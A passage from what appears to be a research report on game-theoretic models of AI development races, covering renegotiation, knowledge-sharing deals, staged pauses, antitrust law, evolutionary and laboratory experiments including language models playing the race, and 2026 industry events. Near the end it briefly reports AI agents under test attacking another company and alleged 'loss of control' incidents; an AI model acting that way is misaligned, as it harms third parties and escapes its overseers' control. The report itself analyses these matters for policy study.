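Both sides concede sooner when development is more dangerous, but not soon enough to offset the added risk. More patient states still hold out longer, which now risks lives as well as delaying agreement. The chance of disaster in this example approaches 20 per cent as the states become more patient or the danger grows.

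How unequally the deals split the benefits matters more. At a discount rate of 10 per cent and a disaster rate of 0.05, the chance that the standoff ends in disaster rises from 4 to 24 per cent if the two deals split the benefits 90 to 10 instead of 60 to 40. To reduce the risk, negotiators should therefore rule out lopsided terms first, even if they cannot yet agree on the exact split. The risk also falls if the states care about more than their own lost benefits. If each regards a disaster as an additional loss worth 20 years of the deal's total benefits, the chance falls from 4 to about 2 per cent.

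These figures assume that both sides see the same danger. When each side knows only its own losses from waiting, the side that loses less holds out longer, so a developer that thinks disaster is unlikely can expect better terms than a frightened one. As in Chicken, this gives a frightened developer a reason to hide its fear.

A deadline can shorten a standoff if nobody can easily extend it. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the decisive concessions came in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress was due to expire. In the Uruguay Round, similar deadlines passed without agreement, and Congress extended the authority. AI developers might regard the approach of AGI as a natural deadline. Fearon finds that states settle faster when the gains from cooperation will last only a short time, because good terms are then worth less. But the terms of a slowdown could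 determine who reaches AGI first, in which case they would matter just as much near the end. Late negotiations could then be as slow as early ones, and could produce a less reliable deal because retaliation would by then be a weak threat.

### Forgiving a violation

If one developer breaks the deal, grim trigger requires both to race forever. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 7, 6, 5 and 3, each then receives 5 a round. Either could propose returning to the deal, and both would gain by agreeing because each would receive 6 a round instead. But a developer that expects to be forgiven has no reason to keep the deal.

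In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) ask which agreements survive when players can renegotiate after every round. They call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is worse for both players than another of its continuations. Grim trigger fails this test because its punishment, endless racing, is worse for both players than mutual restraint.

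A punishment can survive renegotiation if it benefits the injured party. Suppose a developer that has raced must hold back for one round while its rival races, after which both return to restraint. The offender gets 3 in that round and the rival gets 7, so the rival has no reason to cancel the punishment. If the offender refuses and races, it gets 5 but faces the same punishment in the next round. It accepts the punishment if its discount factor is at least 2/3, compared with the 1/2 that grim trigger needs. In Chicken, punishments in which the offender yields already benefit the injured party.

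Farrell and Maskin generalise the idea. Sufficiently patient players can sustain a pair of payoffs if there is a suitable punishment for each player. The punishment must hold that player below its agreed payoff even when it makes its best reply, and must give the other player at least as much as the agreement does. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, found an error in the proof and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions. The one-round punishment above does not depend on the proof, since its incentives can be calculated directly.

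If racing endangers everyone, a fine would be safer than punishing a violation by letting the injured developer race. *Renegotiation Proof Relational Contracts* (2013) makes this comparison for cartels. Their members are tempted to overlook a violation because a price war would hurt all of them, whereas the violator's competitors gain from a fine. An AI developer could pay in chips, money or access to its models. But an offender can refuse to pay, so the fine still needs to be backed by a threat that does not require the offender's consent, and the parties might renegotiate that threat too.

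### Deals that a growing lead undoes

Punishment also has to remain possible. Fearon points out that tit-for-tat can fail when current dealings change future bargaining power, because the side that gains power may no longer fear retaliation. A leading developer could honour a deal while its rival might still catch up, then abandon it once the rival no longer can.

Suppose a leader offers to pay a laggard each year to stay out of the race. Winning is worth 10 to the laggard, which has a 30 per cent chance of winning if it races now. Each year it waits lowers that chance by 10 percentage points, so the value of its option to race falls from 3 to 2, 1 and then 0. Once the option is worthless, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this, so in the last year when it still has a chance, it keeps any money already paid and races. The leader therefore has no reason to pay in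 that year either, and by backward induction the deal fails at the start, although both might have preferred it to a race.

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford and Trager (2022) find this problem in a fuller model. Cash deals tend to unravel when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the decisive technology is far away, because the laggard can then predict fairly well when it will no longer be relevant to the race. When discoveries are rare, the payments may last long enough for the laggard to accept them.

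### Trading knowledge for restraint

Stafford and Trager propose compensating the laggard with knowledge instead. Two states accumulate discoveries, any of which might be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that gives its discoverer a permanent advantage and ends the race. Research costs money and occasionally causes accidents that harm both states. Under the agreement, the laggard stops its research, and whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, which keeps the gap constant. If either state breaks the agreement, both go back to racing.

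If the gap stays constant, the laggard could re-enter the race at any time with the same prospects as before, which solves the problem that made the cash deal fail. The laggard also gets tested technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's accidents. In return, the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first.

Whether both states want this bargain depends on how far behind the laggard is. In one of the draft's examples, the state that reaches the breakthrough first gains 1 a period and the other loses 4. Both want the agreement if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, it would rather try to overtake. If it is three or more behind, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even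 a distant laggard would keep researching. When they are worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind will stay out of the race with or without a deal.

Higher stakes can make this agreement easier to reach. If coming second means losing 1 per period instead of 4, no gap makes an agreement possible in the example, because the leader fears a race too little to share. In the RAND model of a repeated race, by contrast, a bigger prize makes restraint harder to sustain, because both countries must resist the temptation to sprint for it. The leader in this agreement never has to give up the prize.

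The bargain prevents the accidents that the laggard would have caused and may reduce the pressure on the leader to cut corners, but the leader still develops AI at full speed. The laggard also has to accept certain defeat in the race. A state that expected the winner to destroy or subjugate it would probably refuse, however much technology it received.

The bargain can work without perfect monitoring. The laggard could research in secret while continuing to receive discoveries, but it would have to hide the results and might reveal itself by causing an accident. In the draft's numerical results, such cheating does not always benefit the laggard, especially if the breakthrough is far off or accidents are very harmful. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can hand them over one at a time on a fixed schedule. This arrangement may break down through bad luck, because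 a leader that makes no new discoveries will eventually have none left to share.

The precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons renounced them in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies compliance. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of weapons technology. Other governments objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, and the final text of 1968 promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. Some of those governments could have built a bomb within a decade, which worried the superpowers, but they were still far enough behind to accept a deal.

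The treaty's record is encouraging but hard to interpret. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. But alliances also discouraged proliferation, and some studies that Stafford and Trager cite find that states receiving civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to pursue weapons. This danger may be greater with AI, because a developer that receives last year's methods can use them to train next year's systems, and AI has no obvious physical boundary like the one between reactor fuel and a bomb.

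### Conditional pledges

In a simpler bargain, each developer pledges to slow down if the other does. Suppose the pledges are binding and take effect only when both developers have signed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 7, 6, 5 and 3, a developer then risks nothing by signing. If its rival also signs, both slow down and get 6. If the rival refuses, both race and get 5, as they would have without the pledges.

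In Chicken, with payoffs of 7, 6, 3 and 1, a developer that expects its rival to give way can get 7 by refusing to sign, while one that expects the mixed equilibrium, worth 5, would sign. A conditional pledge removes the fear of being the only one to hold back, but a developer may still refuse to sign in the hope of doing better than equal restraint.

If each developer promises to slow down only after the other does, both can keep their promises without ever slowing down. A third party could avoid this by announcing a date on which both pledges take effect. The pledges also need a trigger that outsiders can check, such as the amount of computing power used in a training run. A developer that makes a non-binding pledge has only told its rival which strategy it will follow, and it still needs a reason to follow it.

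With several developers, a pledge can take effect once enough have signed. A developer that holds out for special terms then risks being left out. Fearon notes that France and Germany used this threat against Britain during negotiations over the Single European Act, when they raised the possibility of forming their own free-trade area. The threat is weaker when the group needs the holdout. A trade bloc can prosper without one country, but a slowdown that omits the leading AI developer may do little to reduce the danger.

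### Slowing down in small steps

Developers who do not trust each other can begin with a short delay and lengthen it if both comply. The START I treaty of 1991 similarly reduced American and Soviet nuclear arsenals in phases over seven years.

Suppose two companies want to delay their next models by 24 weeks in all. Each company gains 1 for every week that both delay, because they can test more thoroughly. If only one delays, it loses 3 a week and its rival, which releases on time, gains 2 a week. If neither delays, both get 0.

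| | One delay of 24 weeks | Twelve delays of 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to a company betrayed at the first step | 72 | 6 |
| Extra gain from cheating at the first step | 24 | 2 |
| Future gains that the cheat gives up | 0 | 22 |
| Confidence an honest company needs in its rival | 75% | 20% |

The last row assumes that an honest rival would complete every step and a dishonest one would cheat at the first. The company could gain 24 under either plan, but it risks only 6 if it can stop after two weeks. It can therefore test even a rival that it thinks will probably cheat.

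A fixed schedule is weak at the end because a company that cheats in the twelfth and final step gives up nothing. By backward induction, a strictly selfish company would therefore cheat from the beginning. The companies could instead make each step a third of the remaining delay, so that a company that cheats always gives up twice what it gains, but the first step would then last eight weeks and raise the possible loss from betrayal to 24. Alternatively, they could apply the two-week rule to every future model, with no announced final release.

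Slowing down in small steps limits what a company loses if its rival breaks the agreement, but only if a short lead stays short. If a two-week lead were enough for one company to sign up most customers, or to start a cycle of AI systems improving their successors, even the first betrayal could be decisive. Delaying releases also does not stop a company from gaining a hidden lead in training, so a staged agreement would have to cover training too, perhaps with embedded evaluators to check it.

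### Antitrust limits on talks between companies

Companies that negotiate such a deal may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and a standard example is an agreement among competitors to produce less. Courts usually condemn agreements of that kind without asking whether they had good effects. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

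Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies these rules to four versions of a coordinated pause proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett:

| Form of pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides independently to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Companies sign a contract to pause when a model fails a safety test | Considerable |
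| Each company contracts with the same auditor, whose findings about one can require all to pause | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help |
| The law requires a pause | None |

Reciprocity without an agreement is therefore legally safer than negotiation. A company may slow down, watch its rivals and speed up again if they do not follow. But it cannot safely discuss with them who should slow down most or what fine a violator should pay, which companies would have to settle in Fearon's bargaining stage. The legal risk of a public conditional pledge probably lies between the two, since one company makes the pledge alone but it takes effect when another accepts.

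OpenAI's charter makes a related promise to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Felstead observes that ceasing to compete could be unilateral, but assisting a rival would presumably need the rival's consent and might amount to an agreement to restrict output. He also notes that the charter does not define which projects would qualify.

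Most cooperation on safety, such as testing each other's models or sharing reports of incidents, would probably survive the rule of reason. Felstead thinks that uncertainty may deter companies anyway, since investigations are expensive and private plaintiffs can sue as well as the government. He suggests several remedies:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects joint research but not limits on output, to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger and are transparent, temporary and open to review.
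- It could exempt exchanges of information about dangerous models from antitrust law, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015.
- The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024.
- Companies could ask the Department of Justice how it would view a particular agreement before they sign it.

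Only the first of these clearly addresses a pause. An exemption for sharing information would let companies warn each other about a dangerous model without letting them agree to stop building similar ones. New guidelines would be quicker than legislation, and Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some chance of them because Andrew Ferguson, the commission's chair, had opposed withdrawing the old ones. But a later administration could change the guidelines, and they would not prevent private lawsuits.

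Legislators have good reason to keep any antitrust exemption narrow. Companies gain from restricting output even when nobody is in danger, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model they may cooperate to share the profits of a risky race. Antitrust law does not stop two governments from negotiating a slowdown, and each could then require its own companies to comply. That would spare the companies the legal risk, but the governments would have to agree on which of them slows down most.

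## Evolutionary models and experiments on repeated races

A company that sees a careless rival prosper may become careless too, without working out any equilibrium. Evolutionary game theory studies this kind of imitation. In its models, players follow simple fixed strategies, and strategies with higher payoffs spread because other players copy them.

### A race in which developers copy success

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model two developers competing for supremacy in some field of AI. The first to complete W steps wins a prize B, which they split if they tie. In each round, a developer chooses either safe development, which costs c and advances it by one step, or unsafe development, which costs nothing and advances it by s steps, where s > 1. The two also share a market income b in each round in proportion to their speeds. A disaster may wipe out everything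 an unsafe developer has earned, with probability p if it never develops safely and p/2 if it does so half the time.

Developers follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe (tit-for-tat). The simulations use a population of 100 developers. A developer occasionally compares its earnings with another's, and is more likely to copy the other's strategy the more the other earns.

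In a short race, the prize is so large that market income hardly matters. Payoffs per round, in multiples of B ÷ W, are then:

- ½ for each of two safe developers, who share the prize.
- (1 − p)s for an unsafe developer facing a safe one. It takes the whole prize if it avoids disaster, and finishes in fewer rounds.
- 0 for the safe developer it beats.
- (1 − p)s ÷ 2 for each of two unsafe developers.

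Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if ½ is more than (1 − p)s ÷ 2, that is, if p is above 1 − 1/s. In a large population, the strategy more likely to take over is the one that earns more when half the population uses each, which game theorists call the risk-dominant strategy. Safe developers then average (½ + 0) ÷ 2, or ¼, and unsafe ones average [(1 − p)s + (1 − p)s ÷ 2] ÷ 2, or ¾(1 − p)s. Safety is therefore the more likely strategy to take over only if p is above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3s).

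When s is 1.5, the boundaries for p are 0.33 and 0.78, the same figures Han and colleagues give. Between these two values, unsafe development takes over even though every developer would earn more if all were safe. In Han and colleagues' simulations, the population mostly settles on unsafe development when p is 0.6 and on the two safe strategies when p is 0.9.

In the notation of the earlier two-action games, with unsafe development as racing, the short race passes through three of them as the danger grows:

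| Disaster probability | T | R | P | S | Game | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | Deadlock | Unsafe |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Unsafe |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0 | Stag Hunt | Unsafe |
| 0.85 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.113 | 0 | Stag Hunt | Safe |

At 0.7, mutual safety is an equilibrium, but a safe developer loses so much against an unsafe one that imitation still favours unsafe development. The race never becomes a game of Chicken, because a disaster leaves an unsafe developer with nothing, which is no worse than what a safe developer gets when it loses.

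Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should enforce safety only when the risk is between 0.33 and 0.67, and that enforcement below 0.33 would hold back useful innovation. The lower boundary depends on their decision to measure earnings per round, which raises the payoff to two unsafe developers because they share the same prize sooner. If only the size of the prize counted, mutual safety would be better at any level of risk, and the dilemma would run from 0 to 0.67. Welfare in the model includes only the developers' earnings, so harm to anyone else doesn't count against unsafe development.

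The dilemma widens as more developers compete, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the safe ones. Its upper boundary rises from 0.78 with two developers to 0.88 with three and 0.94 with five.

Imitation also requires earlier races whose winners developers can copy. Han and colleagues assume these exist, because they describe AI as having many separate fields, each with its own race. If one race for AGI settles everything, there will be no later race in which to copy the winner's strategy.

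### Why retaliation fails in a short race

In the short race, conditional and unconditional safety have the same threshold, 0.78. A conditionally safe developer starts safe, falls half a step behind an unsafe rival, and then matches the rival's speed for the rest of the race. It never catches up, so the rival still wins the whole prize and loses nothing to the retaliation.

In an ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, being exploited once lowers a player's payoff for one round. With the earlier payoffs of 7, 6, 5 and 3 and an average of W rounds, tit-for-tat earns 6W against itself and 5W − 2 against a rival that always races. That rival earns 5W + 2 against tit-for-tat and 5W against another player that always races. Tit-for-tat is therefore risk-dominant if the game lasts more than four rounds on average, while unconditional restraint never is.

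A long race is more like that game, because the income from each round outweighs the distant prize. Han and colleagues also allow a chance in each round that an unsafe developer is found out and earns nothing in that round. With their values of 4 for b, 1 for c and 1.5 for s, their formulas give these thresholds for the disaster probability:

| | Short race | Long race, nobody found out | Long race, found out half the time |
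|---|---|---|---|
| Developers earn more if all are safe | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| "Always safe" spreads against "always unsafe" | 0.78 | 0.64 | Any risk |
| "Conditionally safe" spreads against "always unsafe" | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Reciprocity now makes a large difference. If unsafe developers are never detected, reciprocity spreads even at risks between 0.25 and 0.50, where developers would earn more if all were unsafe. Han and colleagues therefore suggest that governments might need to encourage risk-taking in a long race.

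That suggestion depends on a payoff formula that favours conditionally safe developers. Against an unsafe rival, such a developer plays unsafe from the second round onwards, but the formula assigns it no risk of disaster. If it faced the same risk as its rival, its threshold would be 0.50, exactly the point at which mutual safety becomes better for both. Reciprocity would still help, and there would be no excess caution for a government to correct.

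Han and colleagues also model a shared disaster, which takes the safe rival's earnings as well. The short-race thresholds don't change, since a safe developer that is behind has almost no earnings to lose. This disaster is milder than a catastrophe in the RAND model, which can leave a country worse off than losing the race would.

### Sanctions and rewards

Retaliation in kind does not work in a short race, so *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds strategies that let safe developers change their rivals' speed. In one, a developer always develops safely but gives up some of its own speed to slow down a rival that was unsafe in the previous round, perhaps by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. In another, a developer gives up some of its own speed to help safe rivals go faster, for example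 by sharing staff or knowledge.

A sanction strong enough to stop both developers removes the dilemma completely. If neither can finish, an unsafe developer no longer wins anything from a sanctioning one, and the threshold for safety to spread falls to 1 − 1/s, the point where mutual safety becomes better for both. The same calculation gives the effect of weaker incentives when s is 1.5:

| Incentive | Safety spreads if disaster probability is above |
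|---|---|
| None | 0.78 |
| Sanction slows each developer by 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Sanction slows each by 1 | 0.60 |
| Sanction slows each by 1.5 or more | 0.33 |
| Mutual rewards speed up each safe developer by 0.5 on balance | 0.67 |

A moderate sanction does little because the unsafe developer still wins, only later. Rewards work by making a pair of safe developers faster. They help only if the receiver gains more speed than the giver loses, because otherwise two developers who reward each other end up no faster.

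Han and colleagues warn that sanctions can lead to over-regulation where the risk is low, while rewards avoid this in several of their scenarios. A rational developer might not carry out a threat to sanction, because bringing both developers to a halt would leave it paying for safety with no income. The same difficulty arose in Chicken, but it does not affect the result for sanctions here, because players in an evolutionary model follow their strategies whether or not doing so is worthwhile at the time.

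### People in the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, tests a version of this race on people. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company competing with another, and saw the rival's last choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. Nobody knew in advance which round would be the last. The winner's prize was 100 units, worth £2.

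Only players who won or tied risked losing everything in a final draw. The probability of this was the share of their choices that were unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 per cent group who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk.

A single round of this race is a Deadlock, so only the final draw can create a dilemma. For two players who each stick to one action throughout, the expected payoffs are:

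| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag Hunt |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag Hunt |

The whole race would be a Prisoner's Dilemma only if the maximum risk were between about 13 and 51 per cent, and none of the groups had a risk in that range. Players who can vary their choices are also tempted to make one unsafe choice and then play safe, because this beats a rival who is always safe by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player who did this would face only a 10 per cent chance of losing everything.

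Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected people to choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but from the second round on, people chose it 56.4 and 55.8 per cent of the time, respectively. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict their development choices, but it did not.

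*Humans Are More Diverse* calculates that the evolutionary model's main setting predicts a fall in unsafe choices from 98 per cent at a maximum risk of 60 per cent to 2 per cent at a maximum risk of 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han could match the data much better by assuming weak imitation and frequent experimentation. Under those assumptions, a player who compares payoffs with someone earning 10 units less copies them almost half the time, so payoffs influence behaviour much less.

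People in the 10 per cent group were unsafe more often, at 64 per cent. But Fernández Domingos and Han added that group after seeing the first results, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. When they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

Their main findings come from exploratory analysis, which they chose after the planned tests had failed:

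- **The rival's last move.** After two safe choices, with the gap between the players at its average, a switch by the rival to unsafe development went with odds of choosing unsafe about 1.8 times as high. That is equivalent to a rise from 50 to 65 per cent.
- **Falling behind.** If both had just been safe, each step behind went with odds about a third higher.
- **The first round.** People who began with an unsafe choice tended to make more of them later.

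The link with the rival's move is the strongest of these, though it is only borderline significant in the preregistered regression, which gives each pair its own baseline. The evidence on falling behind is too weak to support the paper's title. The relationship is barely significant in one specification (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). It reverses after a player's own unsafe choice, and in the simpler regressions players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development. This may be partly because unsafe choices had put them ahead.

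Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their analysis does not establish causes and that they did not vary the competition itself. Because no participants developed alone, the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe behaviour came from having a rival.

The most important limitation is that an unsafe winner could lose only its own earnings, which left its rival no worse off. A player with no hope of catching up had no reason to be safe, because unsafe choices earned more in each round and only winners risked losing their earnings. If a laggard's unsafe choices could destroy both companies, the laggard would have some reason to choose safely, and the leader would have a reason to care what the laggard did.

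### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, which shares both of these authors, put seven language models into the two-player race, each playing against a copy of itself. The study also measured how much a player's last-seen rival move contributed to a statistical prediction of its next choice:

| Player | Unsafe choices in first five rounds | Share of predictive weight on rival's last move |
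|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development almost as often as people did, but it hardly responded to its rival. The figure for Claude Opus 5 is misleading for another reason. The model and the copy it played against were both unsafe in nearly every round at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest, so the rival's last move mostly reflects the risk level.

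People's play varied far more than that of any one model. The researchers grouped similar sequences of play into eleven patterns. People produced all eleven, while every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into two. A simulation that uses copies of one model to represent an industry would therefore leave out most of the variety that people show.

Describing a company's executive in the prompt as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the rate of unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. Among people, measured appetite for risk had almost no correlation with how they played. The two results are not directly comparable, because the prompt instructs the model how to behave, but the size of the prompt's effect means that a model's rate of unsafe play under one description of its role is a poor guide to how it would act under another.

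It is also uncertain how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. The larger models may do better, but the study did not test them this way.

### One-shot dilemmas and Chicken

*GT-HarmBench* gave 15 language models 1,535 written scenarios, each of which they played once. It scores an action as correct if it belongs to the outcome with the highest total payoff:

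| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 490 | 379 | 317 |
| Average score | 47% | 77% | 57% |
| Lowest | 2% (Grok 4.1 Fast) | 36% (Qwen3 8B) | 20% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Highest | 98% (Claude 4.5 Opus) | 92% (Claude 4.5 Opus) | 85% (Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 8B) |

The models seem more cooperative in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but part of the difference comes from the scoring. In many of the Chicken scenarios, the total payoff is the same whether one side yields or both hold back, so a model can score well with either outcome, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma only mutual restraint counts. The higher score in Chicken also agrees with theory, because holding back is sometimes the best reply in that game.

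Changing the scenarios improved outcomes by up to 31 per cent, and adding a mediator worked best. This fits the earlier argument that a mediator can help players of Chicken, although here the players were AI models given a written description of a mediator.

Experiments with people, such as Friedman and Oprea's, also find more cooperation when a Prisoner's Dilemma continues. A 2018 survey of repeated Prisoner's Dilemma experiments by Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette helps explain this cooperation. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that the survey found many people play reciprocal strategies similar to tit-for-tat, while others always cooperate or always defect, and that appetite for risk is usually a weak predictor of their choice of strategy. Both findings resemble the results of the paper's own race experiment, where the rival's last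 move mattered more than attitudes to risk.

None of this work tests Oye's suggestion that repetition may harm cooperation in Chicken. The laboratory race is not Chicken at any level of risk, and GT-HarmBench's players never face the same rival twice. A direct test would have two groups play Chicken with the same payoffs, one with a new opponent every round and the other with the same opponent throughout. If Oye is right, the fixed pairs should crash more often in the early rounds, as each player tries to show that it will not yield.

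### From players to companies

An experiment can test how people reason inside a game, but the experimenter invents the payoffs, so the rate of 56 per cent unsafe choices does not estimate how often AI companies cut corners. The lack of any visible response to a rise in maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent is more informative, because most race models assume that players respond to such changes. If executives behave similarly, heavier penalties for a company's own accidents may affect its choices less than the models predict.

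AI companies may well behave differently from the participants. A company can spend months on a decision that participants made in under two minutes, with specialists to calculate the risk and billions of dollars at stake instead of £2. It can also talk to its rivals and lobby for rules, which the participants could not do. But the danger of an AI system is much harder to assess than a risk shown as a percentage on a screen, so more effort may not make a company act more like the rational player in the theory.

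The tendency to answer an unsafe move with another is the finding most likely to generalize, since it also appears in ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma experiments. Repeating the race with a disaster that ruins both players would show whether people still match a reckless rival when both could lose everything. Having some participants develop alone would show how much of their recklessness comes from competition.

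The results for language models are more directly relevant to companies if executives or officials ask these models for strategic advice. In GT-HarmBench's scenario about autonomous weapons, Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. Two rivals with the same interests could then receive opposite advice because they use different models, or because one described itself to the model as a bold competitor.

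## How well the models fit AI development in practice

Unlike players in a laboratory race, AI developers have to guess their payoffs and how far ahead their rivals are. In 2026, AI companies announced pauses, made public pledges and signed an accord at the White House, while the United States and China began talks on AI risks. Researchers can still check several of the models' assumptions against these events, and ask whether any of the games would have predicted what developers did.

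### Repeated competition

AI companies clearly compete more than once. In September, Alberto's blog post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* argued that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would find it hard to catch up. By late November, Mowshowitz's blog post *AI #196* was quoting users who disagreed about which model was best. One said Google's new Gemini Neon had solved problems that no other model, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2, could solve. Another thought OpenAI's Astra was far ahead at writing. Such comments are weak evidence about who leads overall, but they suggest that rivals can challenge a lead within months.

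Heads of state also meet repeatedly. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May and in Washington in September, with a third meeting due in Shenzhen in November and a fourth expected in December. A one-shot game leaves out the fact that a government that broke a promise made in September would face the other side again within two months.

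An ordinary repeated game assumes that every round is the same, which does not fit the recent pace of AI development. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The figures give each model's log-perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. By this measure, a year of development now changes a company's position about seven times as much as it used to. Dynamic models can include such a change.

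Faster progress also leaves less time for retaliation. In the OpenAI essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would have taken a developer almost three years at the old rate, but would take less than five months at the new one.

Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation. The acceleration began well before the September pledges, so it does not show whether anyone has slowed down since making them.

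### What rivals can see of each other

The same figures are rare evidence of how long a change of pace can stay hidden. The acceleration began with models released around February, and OpenAI published the data about nine months later, in November. Competitors could have guessed some of it earlier by using the models. In Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, a nine-month lag would be far too long for pacing if one time unit represents a year, but short enough if it represents ten years.

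Developers usually treat pretraining metrics as trade secrets, and other companies' figures are unavailable, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI acknowledges that publishing its own metrics helps competitors, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross it only after they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

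Perplexity would be difficult to compare across companies because they train and test their models on different data. It also misses some kinds of progress. Training a model to reason step by step can make it much more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a company could obey a limit on perplexity alone and still race.

A slowdown in releases would be an even less reliable sign of restraint. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, said research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Competitors would then learn less about each other while development continued at the same speed.

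A developer's safety failures can be as hard for competitors to see as its progress. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general alleged the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If he is right, a competitor that judged OpenAI by this attack alone, its best-known accident, would have had a poor idea of how carefully the company was working.

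### Whether one winner would end the race

Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country will develop AGI, and define AGI as a discontinuous change from existing AI. OpenAI's experience in mathematics gives some support to the idea of sudden change, because a modest improvement in prediction brought a large jump in what its model could do. Pachocki reports that once the company used a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, it began to produce groundbreaking results one after another.

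But other developers gained this ability too. By late November, Mowshowitz was reporting major proofs from Anthropic and further proofs from Google. A sudden advance therefore does not end the race unless the winner can stop others from repeating it or use it decisively before they do.

Mathematics may be a poor guide to what happens when AI improves AI, because a better training method could help a company find still better methods, while proving a theorem does not directly help it prove the next one faster. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of discoveries like the one in mathematics could conceivably come in 2027 in pretraining, the phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Game models without a final winner therefore fit the period so far better, but this is little evidence about which models will fit a period in which AI does most of the research.

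### Whether developers can undo a pause

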